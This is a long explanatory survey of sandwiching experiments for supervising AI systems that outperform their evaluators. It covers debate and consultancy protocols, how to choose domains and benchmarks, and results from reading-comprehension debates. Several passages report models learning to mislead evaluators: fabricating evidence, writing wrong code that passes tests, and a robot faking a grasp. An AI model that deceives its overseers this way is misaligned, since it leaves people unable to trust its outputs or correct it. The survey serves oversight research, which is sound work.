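# Choosing domains and evaluator skill levels for experiments on overseeing superhuman AI

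## What a sandwiching experiment is and what it stands in for

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Researchers pick a task on which the system's ability falls between those of two groups of people. The less skilled group tries to get reliable work out of the system, with the kind of help the researchers want to test. The researchers then check that work against an answer key or the more skilled group's judgment. The experiment stands in for a future in which AI systems outperform every human at some important task and there is no more-skilled group to check the work.

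### Why feedback from people can fail

Developers commonly steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works well when a person can recognize good output on sight. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy for anyone to recognize. An evaluator compared pairs of short video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

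The same release describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it looked to evaluators as if it were grasping it. The developers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. They could do this because they could see what the evaluators had missed.

Text and code offer more room for errors of this sort. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected human evaluation on two tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but its correctness barely changed. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.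 On passage questions, when the reward model was trained on human judgments of that task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. The trained models fabricated supporting evidence, and wrote less readable programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators ran.

The models were small and the evaluators hurried, and for programs the reward was passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for human ratings, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But nobody had tried to make the models misleading. The general problem, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, is that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

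*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why raters can't tell whether an answer is good, including cognitive biases, missing knowledge of the subject, and a limited capacity to work through hard problems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds limited attention and moral blind spots. More time and better instructions would help with some of this, but not much with the example from the board game Go in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). A person shown a move chosen by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, can't judge the move without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

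### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems outperform them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term with a narrower meaning, using it for goals that are too expensive to check often, such as those of a cleaning robot that cannot ask whether somebody still wants each stray object it finds. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) applied it to systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A bigger budget allows more frequent checks, but it helps little when nobody available for hire can judge the work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier AI lab has been documented using scalable oversight protocols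 in production, so the evidence about them comes mostly from experiments.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the Go example, a second copy of AlphaZero would answer the first one's move with a countermove, and the two would keep playing until the end of the game, when even a novice can see who has the higher score.

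Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison condition for debate. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, though *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. Studies define consultancy differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, does not force the consultant to defend false answers. This matters when comparing results, because debate can more easily outperform consultancy when the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

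### Where the design came from

In 2019 no AI system could conduct a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed running the experiment with people in all the roles. Two experts would debate a question from their field that has an agreed answer. One would argue honestly, the other would lie, and a layperson would decide between them. The field could be physics, law, cricket or local customs, as long as the judge did not know it. Their paper also sets out criteria for choosing the questions.

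They had tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In the first debate, the layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding to correct it. In the second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. They also guessed, based on what they called "only intuition", that debate might correct a strong judge's mistakes and magnify a weak judge's, in which case it would work only above some threshold of judge ability.

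Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 to put an actual model in the middle. By then language models had absorbed more about many subjects than most people ever learn, without reliably putting it to use. Cotra's leading case was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time. It had plausibly taken in enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra suggested "sandwiching" such a model between people less capable than it and people more capable than it, and then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. The proposal came with three examples:

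- Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles themselves, then try to get the same performance out of a model.
- Specialists in economics or physics train a model to give long-form answers in their field. People who know very little about the field try to match the result.
- People fluent in both English and French train a model to translate between them. People who are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it, try to do as well.

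The help might include models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting a problem among many people, or better training for the evaluators. This makes little commercial sense, since competent overseers are available and the researchers choose not to use them. Cotra acknowledged this and regarded it as the point. The aim was to find techniques that work across domains and keep working as models improve, and a company that already employs experts has little reason to look for such techniques.

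### Three roles and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure with three roles. The expert evaluators have all the skills and knowledge they need to oversee the task, and they try in good faith to do so. The model has most or all of the skills the task requires but cannot be relied on to apply them. The non-expert participants understand what the task is and want it done properly. However, they lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they cannot do the task reliably or tell whether the model has done it.

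The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. A model is capable of a task, as the term is used here, if a modest intervention, such as a moderate amount of extra training on good examples, would make it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. Unlike the notion of misalignment in popular discussion, this one doesn't involve hostile intent. For example, a model that has memorized both sound and debunked medicine, and produces either depending on how a question is worded, counts as misaligned.

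Work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get the model to perform well until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts join only after that, to review the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

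The central rule is that experts stay out until the end. During the inner loop, the non-experts may not use any input from experts, including anything experts have already written. Non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a model, for example, could not consult a clinician or a medical journal. The rule is this strict because the experiment imitates overseeing a system that surpasses all experts, where nobody could run an outer loop to correct mistakes. Bowman and colleagues therefore want methods that let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt.

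Few experiments follow the full procedure. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in their first trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants never had to work out for themselves when a strategy had become trustworthy. People helped by the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Michael and colleagues, who call their study a variant of sandwiching, used human debaters in place of a powerful AI.

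The roles are looser still in a more recent paper, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which aims to help non-experts guide a model that writes requirements documents for websites. The user sets the standard of success because they know what they want the website to do, but they lack the expertise to spell it out or verify the result. In the large-scale runs, one AI model played the user and another did the scoring. This setup is very different from Cotra's example of monolingual translators, but the three positions are still recognizable.

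### What the comparison assumes

The case for sandwiching rests on the analogy that a novice is to today's model as an expert is to a superhuman system. Bowman and colleagues describe participants as having many tools, including a capable but untrustworthy AI, but no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions are correct. People overseeing a superhuman system would be in the same position, except that no one could catch their mistakes before those mistakes had consequences. For a sandwiching result to carry over to superhuman systems, three things must hold.

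The gap between the judge and the debaters in an experiment has to be similar in kind to the gap between a human expert and a superhuman system. Michael and colleagues created a gap by letting the debaters read a short story and hiding it from the judge. Most judges could have closed that gap by reading for half an hour. An expert facing a superhuman system might lack something that reading can't provide, as a Go player facing AlphaZero does. A protocol can be very good at getting missing facts to a judge and still do little for a judge who couldn't follow the reasoning even with all the facts.

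Evaluators must also fail in similar ways. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, some participants accepted confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them. Experts know more, but they also have more settled opinions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. If novices err mainly by trusting the model and experts err mainly by trusting their own opinions, a protocol that made people more skeptical of the model would help novices but could make experts' judgments worse.

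Finally, the method must not depend on something that only novices or only weak models have. Novices could draw on existing expert knowledge, which the ban on expert materials is meant to keep out of the experiment. Weak models have faults that help people spot their errors. Participants in the same trial found it useful to restart the conversation, ask the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, and look for contradictions. That works on a model that is unsure or careless, but a stronger one might give the same wrong answer every time or deliberately avoid contradicting itself. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore reserves sandwiching-style tests for models that are not scheming, meaning that they are not trying to confound the people who evaluate them.

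Cotra gave a reason to expect the results to transfer. If researchers keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools, and similar tools work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The argument is much weaker for a large jump. It does suggest that researchers need evidence from several domains and ability levels, rather than a single success with one group of novices on one set of questions.

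The future superhuman system cannot be tested yet, so experimenters approximate its relation to experts by choosing a domain and the skill level of the evaluators. The domain largely determines what the evaluators lack and whether anyone can supply trustworthy reference answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and recruited non-experts to judge debates about them.

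The evaluators' skill level determines how wide the gap is, and whether there is one at all. On each of two tasks, Bowman and colleagues had to drop one of their five participants because that person beat the model's best score without help. One seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Neither was an expert in any formal sense, and both might have served as novices on a different set of questions. Skill level also matters if the threshold that Irving and Askell suspected is real, because an experiment with evaluators of a single level would then show whether debate works for them but not how close they were to the threshold.

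## What makes a domain suitable

A domain here is a subject together with a kind of task, so answering questions about contract law and drafting contracts are different domains. The most detailed list of what to look for in one is in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell wrote it for debates in which people play all the roles, but most of it applies whenever someone judges answers they could not have produced. They ask for the following:

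1. The researchers know the true answer from a source other than the debate. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the debate reached it.
2. The false answers are plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one in advance. If the truth is obvious, the honest debater wins however poor the judge is.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, asking the judge directly works just as well.
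4. A complete argument for the right answer is too long to fit in the debate. A debater who could write out a full proof could ignore the other side, and nobody would learn whether the exchange helps.
5. The judge can check some facts, either by recognizing them as true or by looking them up. If the debaters see the result of a coin flip and the judge does not, no amount of debate will help.
6. Lying leaves no "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make something up. These can give away a human liar, but an AI might not have them.
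7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results, even when researchers compare many versions of the protocol.
8. Optionally, the task involves a known bias. Debate might help a judge set aside a racial bias by pointing it out, or it might make the bias worse.
9. Ideally, the task is realistic, and resembles the questions in science, mathematics or ethics that people will want AI to answer.

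Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, because developers could train a model directly on a key if they had one. But researchers need known answers to measure whether debate works, so Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers only the experimenters and debaters know, and moving later to complex questions that involve values.

### Where the requirements conflict

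A single experiment may not be able to meet every criterion on the list. Irving and Askell say that requiring known answers and plausible false answers essentially means choosing questions that are "not too hard" and "not too easy". Every further restriction makes it harder to find enough questions and people.

Artificial tasks can meet these criteria much more easily. In one debate game, two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge does not see. One debater tells the truth about which animal it is, and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles on the image and describe their contents, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. By arguing about smaller and smaller regions, the honest debater can push the liar into a claim that one pixel disproves. The answers are certain, the supply of photos is endless, and in informal play the honest debater won most of the time. However,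 the game has little to do with any real use of AI, and a judge can ruin it by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest debater can do this easily, while a human liar struggles to invent details that fast.

Debates between experts are more realistic, but suitable debaters are scarce and expensive, and the correct answer is only as certain as the agreement in their field. Most experts also have no practice at constructing a coherent but misleading story, except perhaps those in law, politics or philosophy. If the dishonest debater lies badly, the honest side wins for a reason that would not apply to a capable AI.

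Tells are easier to remove if judges read a finished transcript, but then judges can't ask questions, so a misunderstanding like the one in Irving and Askell's first expert debate can go uncorrected. As a compromise, one judge asked questions during their second debate and others read the transcript afterwards.

Testing for a bias can conflict with the need for a long argument. Psychologists have studied in detail how people choose between gambles, such as $2 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. A short calculation may be enough to prove which option is better, so a lying debater would have few ways to mislead the judge.

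Checkable facts are a particular problem for sandwiching. Irving and Askell would let debaters in physics quote a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia, whereas Bowman and colleagues forbid non-experts to use anything experts have written. The stricter rule prevents evaluators from looking up the answer, though it can also leave them with no reliable source to check claims against. In the computer science debates, debaters could cite part of a definition on Wikipedia but not a page that directly answered the question. This seems a reasonable compromise, since people overseeing a superhuman system would have reference books, but none containing the answer.

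The conflict between known answers and realism is harder to resolve. Many oversight protocols split a difficult task into subtasks and assume that a person can judge each one correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts may disagree even about the subtasks when a research task lacks clear standards. How often this happens in alignment research is unknown, and experiments that use only questions with agreed answers cannot measure it.

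They also leave out much of what overseers do at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticize the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks. They interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, who use AI agents to write software. The developers configured the agents, planned the work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. An experiment that hands people a finished answer tests only the last of these steps. Some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same mistake evaluators made in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

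Researchers can sometimes use a partial source of truth. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and randomly gave them names that sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't decide it. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such decisions and seeing whether the influence of the name shrinks. Zhou and colleagues made a different compromise by judging website requirements on whether they matched what the user intended. This standard is realistic but less clear-cut than an answer key.

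### Why Cotra set Go aside

Go meets several of these requirements unusually well. The rules determine who has won, and programs play far better than people. But Cotra considered it a poor case study for alignment. A program such as AlphaGo Zero learns from wins and losses, which a computer can score exactly, and enough training on that signal can bring out the program's full abilities. People's inability to judge its moves therefore doesn't hold it back.

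Health advice is a suitable domain because no simple formula scores it. Training has to rely on human examples or ratings, which may fall short of what the model has learned. Cotra called such tasks "fuzzy" and wanted researchers to concentrate on them. Self-driving cars are mostly unsuitable because simple measures, such as the distance to other cars and the position in the lane, seem to be good enough for training. The more obvious the training signal, the less researchers learn about alignment from a project.

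The argument is persuasive about which training problems need solving, but Go can still be useful for studying evaluators. Researchers could withhold the result of a game and test whether debate helps weak players judge a position. They would have a system stronger than any human and a reliable way to check the verdicts, and few other domains offer both. They wouldn't learn how the method performs when people disagree about what counts as good.

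### Four criteria for a sandwiching project

A follow-up to Cotra's proposal set out four criteria for choosing a project. The project needs an aligned metric, meaning a measure of success that comes from experts or another source of truth. The model must be capable of outperforming the people who label its training data. Simple methods must leave headroom, so they must fall short of what is possible on the metric. Finally, the researchers need a natural plan of attack, an approach simple enough to try first and likely to make the model better than its labelers.

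Headroom is the most important addition to Irving and Askell's list. Models should fall well short of what is possible, mainly because they were trained toward the wrong objective. If they do badly because they lack ability, we learn little about oversight from the experiment. In the weak form of this criterion, a larger model scores higher, but a better objective would also produce a much higher score at the same size, as in an earlier project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In the strong form, larger models do no better, or remain far below what is possible however large they get. The strong form is more useful because building a bigger model would not solve the problem, and it is probably closer to the situation with superhuman systems.

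The follow-up applies the criteria to a proposed task, answering questions about a document that nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Each labeler would see only a snippet of about 200 tokens, or 150 words.

- The metric got 5 out of 5, because people who read the whole document can check the answers.
- The model got 3, because its advantage comes from an artificial restriction on the labelers. Good questions would also be hard to find. If one snippet contains the answer, oversight is too easy, and if the answer requires combining many passages, the model might fail too.
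- Headroom got only 2. A model trained on short documents, which labelers can read in full, might already do nearly as well on long ones, and a larger model would probably do better still.
- The plan of attack got 4. One model would learn to check whether a snippet supports an answer, a second to find the most convincing snippet, and a third to choose the answer with the best support. This could go wrong when a snippet is misleading out of context or when its relevance only becomes clear after several steps.

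The example shows why a domain also needs headroom. Known answers and a large gap between model and evaluator are not enough if an ordinary method already gets most questions right.

### GPQA and the loss of headroom

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that nearly meets the requirements for known answers and plausible false ones. The experts also tried each other's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were really hard for physicists, according to a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. Experts with PhD-level knowledge of the relevant field answered 65% correctly, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, even with access to the web. Guessing among four options gives 25%.

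Researchers often use the 198 "diamond" questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) says that expert validators answered these correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. A question that each non-expert had an even chance of getting right would still pass the non-expert filter half the time, so anyone using the set should measure how well their own evaluators do without help.

Those human scores are now mainly of historical interest. As of September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in Vals AI's ranking, 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. A model with that score gets about nine of the 198 questions wrong. An evaluator who accepted all its answers would also score 95%. This is the deferral baseline, and a protocol could improve on it only by catching some of those nine errors.

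GPQA still works for debates in which researchers assign one side a wrong answer, and for experiments with a weaker model, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored about 54%. But the results then depend on assigned wrong answers or an outdated model's mistakes, which may not resemble the errors a current model makes when trying to answer correctly.

Many other tests have the same problem. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) explains that tests usually consist of short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts do better than AI, and that this recipe no longer produces difficult tests. It recommends giving up at least one of these features, but some are better to give up than others for sandwiching. For example, Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions each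 part first appears in. The top models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. A task like this has plenty of headroom, but an ordinary person doesn't need help from a model that is worse at it.

Dropping the requirement of easy grading is more promising. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI suggests doing the same in other professions whose members already judge each other's writing, such as law and journalism. This would bring experiments closer to Cotra's fuzzy tasks, but researchers would have to pay for expert judgment and accept some disagreement among the experts.

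### FindTheFlaws and the location of errors

A task also becomes harder if the evaluator has to say what is wrong with an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) contains long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, a constructed language designed to have an unambiguous grammar. Experts validated the solutions or identified the errors in them, in some of the sets sentence by sentence.

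The medical errors are mistakes that models made on their own. For the science questions, which come from GPQA, experts reviewed and usually rewrote drafts of flawed solutions. The instructions in the longer version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), called for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet and use a calculator, and for a clear first error that other experts would agree on. These instructions put several of Irving and Askell's requirements into practice.

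Finding the error is a stronger test than judging whether a solution is correct or flawed. Half of the science solutions are flawed, so a guess gives the right verdict half the time but rarely identifies the error. A judge can also reject a flawed solution because of a step that was sound. Scoring only the verdict counts this as a success, even though a debater who can persuade a judge to reject a sound step might also persuade the judge to reject a sound solution.

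Recchia and colleagues add a reason related to training. If judges get worse as questions get harder, their verdicts don't show whether they are making more mistakes that favor neither side or whether debaters are winning with specious arguments. The second possibility is more dangerous because training would then reward dishonesty.

The results support the distinction. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse than both at identifying the errors. The table below compares the best model on each task with human experts. The verdict scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the judge accepts most of the correct solutions and most of the solutions it accepts are correct.

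| Set | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Error identified, best model | Error identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Contract and evidence law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Science | 0.80 | none | 69% | none |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | none | 87% | none |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
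| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | none | none | 40% | 26% |

The human figures need careful interpretation. In *FindTheFlaws*, one clinician judged the solutions to the medical exam questions, accepting 92% of the correct ones but rejecting only 44% of the flawed ones. On surgery, where the figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, people did about as well as the best model. The sets differ in other ways, but relying on one person may explain at least part of the contrast.

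The last row of the table is the hardest case and perhaps the most relevant. It covers arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Both models and programmers often missed the faults in these arguments. The programmers also disagreed with each other about what the faults were, so the low scores may partly reflect ambiguity.

Experts can disagree about the location of an error even in technical subjects. Recchia and colleagues had no human scores for science and mathematics, so they gave OpenAI's o3 both solutions, told it which was flawed, and asked for the first error. It agreed with the solutions' authors 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics, so a perfect score may be impossible for anyone. These figures carry some uncertainty because another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Errors planted by experts may also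 differ from those of a model trained to win debates.

### Contract law, Lojban and competition mathematics

Different domains fail on different requirements. The ratings below assume laypeople are judging a current model's answers, and they would change with different questions.

| Requirement | Contract law | Lojban translation | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | For settled rules only | Mostly, but several translations may be good | Yes |
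| Plausible false answers | Yes | Yes | Yes for proofs, less for answers that are easy to test |
| Model knows more than the evaluator | Usually | Almost always | Usually |
| Full argument too long to state | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Checkable facts | Contract wording and statutes | Dictionary and grammar entries | Individual steps |
| Enough questions and experts | Good questions are expensive | Few fluent speakers | Plenty |
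| Known biases | Sympathy for one party | Few | Few |
| Training needs human judgment | Yes | For meaning more than grammar | For proofs more than final answers |
| Headroom | Probably some | Shrinking | Little |
| Realism | High | Low | Moderate |

Tells depend mostly on how the researchers present the debate, and the plan of attack depends on the protocol, so neither helps much to distinguish the three.

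Contract law is the most realistic of these. It would test whether evaluators can weigh competing readings of a text and apply a rule they have just learned, while setting aside their own sense of what is fair. It would be a poor test of whether a protocol finds the truth in disputed cases, because those cases may have no agreed answer. The reason for a verdict can also be unclear when the verdict itself is clear. In Recchia and colleagues' results, the legal expert's verdicts closely matched the reference labels, but the expert described the same error only 59% of the time. The set has only 40 solutions, which works out to ten questions, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

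Lojban is useful because almost nobody knows it. Researchers can be fairly sure that their evaluators start from nothing, yet the evaluators can still look up words and rules one at a time. A translation experiment would show whether people can supervise knowledge they lack when they can check it in small pieces. It would show little about overseers with strong opinions, since few people have opinions about Lojban, and a sentence is usually too short for a long argument. The scores in the table of results are only indirect evidence, because the Lojban questions in *FindTheFlaws* are about whether sentences are grammatical. They do suggest that headroom can disappear quickly. All the models in the 2025 version were well below the experts at identifying errors, but by the 2026 version o3 had caught up with the experts.

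Competition mathematics has the most reliable answers and a large supply of problems, and it would test whether an evaluator can follow a long chain of reasoning that they couldn't have produced. But Cotra's objection to Go applies to much of it, because a computer can check numerical answers and train the model without human judgment. Proofs written in ordinary language are a better choice, especially if the evaluator must find the first faulty step. Epoch AI lists mathematics among the subjects in which the usual kind of test has stopped working, so researchers would probably need to plant errors or use a weaker model. They would also learn little from mathematics about questions that are hard because they involve interpretation or values.

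A model's position between novices and experts can also change between domains. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the stronger models in *FindTheFlaws* at judging programs and medical answers, but it did unusually badly on law. Researchers who move an experiment to a new domain therefore need to measure the model, the evaluators and the experts again before assuming that the model still falls between novices and experts.

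## Ways to give the model an advantage over the evaluator

A model may outscore an evaluator because it has read something the evaluator hasn't, or because it can follow reasoning that the evaluator can't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats these cases alike. It assumes that each participant has a single level of capability, that higher capability means higher accuracy when answering alone, and that the judge is less capable than at least one of the two advisers. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable and let researchers easily measure the skill gap as a difference in accuracy.

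But suppose that two people each answer 60% of their questions correctly without help. One hasn't read the story that the questions are about. The other has a physics textbook open but has never studied physics. Their accuracy is the same, yet a single page of the story might be enough to help the first person, while another page of physics might do nothing for the second. Experimenters can create at least five kinds of gap, depending on what the evaluator lacks:

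| What the evaluator lacks | How to produce the gap | What it imitates in a superhuman system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recruit people who haven't studied the subject | Knowing more facts than any person could learn | Facts that no human has discovered |
| The source | Hide a text or image that the debaters can see | Having access to more material than people can go through | Any difference in ability to understand the material |
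| Time | Set a short deadline | Working much faster than the people in charge | Problems that stay hard however long people work on them |
| Capacity to calculate | Choose problems with long chains of steps, or give only the model a tool | Planning further ahead than people can follow | Disagreement about goals and rules, which are usually clear |
| Concepts | Ask about ideas that take years of study to understand | Reasoning with ideas that people don't have | Ideas that no human teacher could explain |

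Real tasks often combine several of these advantages. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A doctor and a lawyer working together could supply that knowledge, but no team could do so if the answer depended on something nobody knows.

### Hidden sources and the QuALITY stories

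The simplest hidden source is the photo in Irving and Askell's single-pixel game. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the judge's only disadvantage is not seeing the photo. In their sample debate, the honest debater points to a dog's floppy ear, and the liar calls it the pointy ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. The liar claims that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that this would create a visible edge in one small rectangle, but the rectangle is all one color. The liar then resigns.

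Several experiments have done the same with stories from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Some people answered each question with unlimited time to read, and others had only 45 seconds with the text. Later researchers could then pick questions that most people got wrong in a hurry but every careful reader got right. They usually kept two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fictional and obscure, evaluators can't rely on what they already know.

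The earliest of these experiments put evaluators at a disadvantage mainly by limiting their time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers and pick up to three supporting excerpts for each. They then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. The workers always saw the full story, sometimes with the excerpts and sometimes with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts helped them, but adding the arguments didn't help any further.

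One possible reason was that the writers couldn't respond to each other. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to add rebuttals, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. The judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The arguments still made no reliable difference when the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

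Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they usually had almost no basis for choosing an answer before the debate started. With human debaters and consultants, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. With GPT-4 in those roles, the difference disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers, which made it easier to catch as a dishonest consultant.

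In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), all the debaters were AI models, and the judges were 21 people and several models. In the main experiment, a debater drafted 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive one. Software marked whether each quotation matched the story. This time debate clearly helped. In further tests with model judges, making debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

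The table shows how often evaluators chose the right answer in each experiment. In the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, evaluators who were given no arguments still saw the excerpts. The figures for the first of these cover only the questions whose wrong answer passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, about half of the total.

| Experiment | Access to the story | No arguments | One adviser | Both sides argue |
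|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | None | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | None | 48% | 54% | 76% |

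These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues compared it with reading the excerpts that both sides had chosen. The later experiments compared it with hearing from one adviser, who could leave out everything that favored the other answer, or with getting no help at all. Debate can easily beat those later alternatives and still add little to a good selection of excerpts from both sides.

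### Why verified quotations help so much

Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could write. Model judges did best when they saw only verified quotations, worse when they saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw arguments without verified quotations. Free-form argument mostly made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they based their decisions mainly on quotations. The most common reason for human judges' errors, contributing to 67% of them, was that the debater with the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages.

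Quotations work well here because the evaluator could have judged the story if allowed to read it. They know the language and understand why people do things, so they can make sense of a relevant sentence once they see it. The software guarantees that the sentence is real. The debaters only have to find it, and each has a reason to point out whatever the other would prefer to hide. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to cases like this. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the evaluator could not tell.

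This kind of gap closes if a debate goes on long enough for the debaters to reveal the entire story, so Michael and colleagues deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges weren't reaching their answers by reading most of it. That result is useful for anyone who has to check a claim against more documents than they could read, although a short story is much smaller than a collection of that size.

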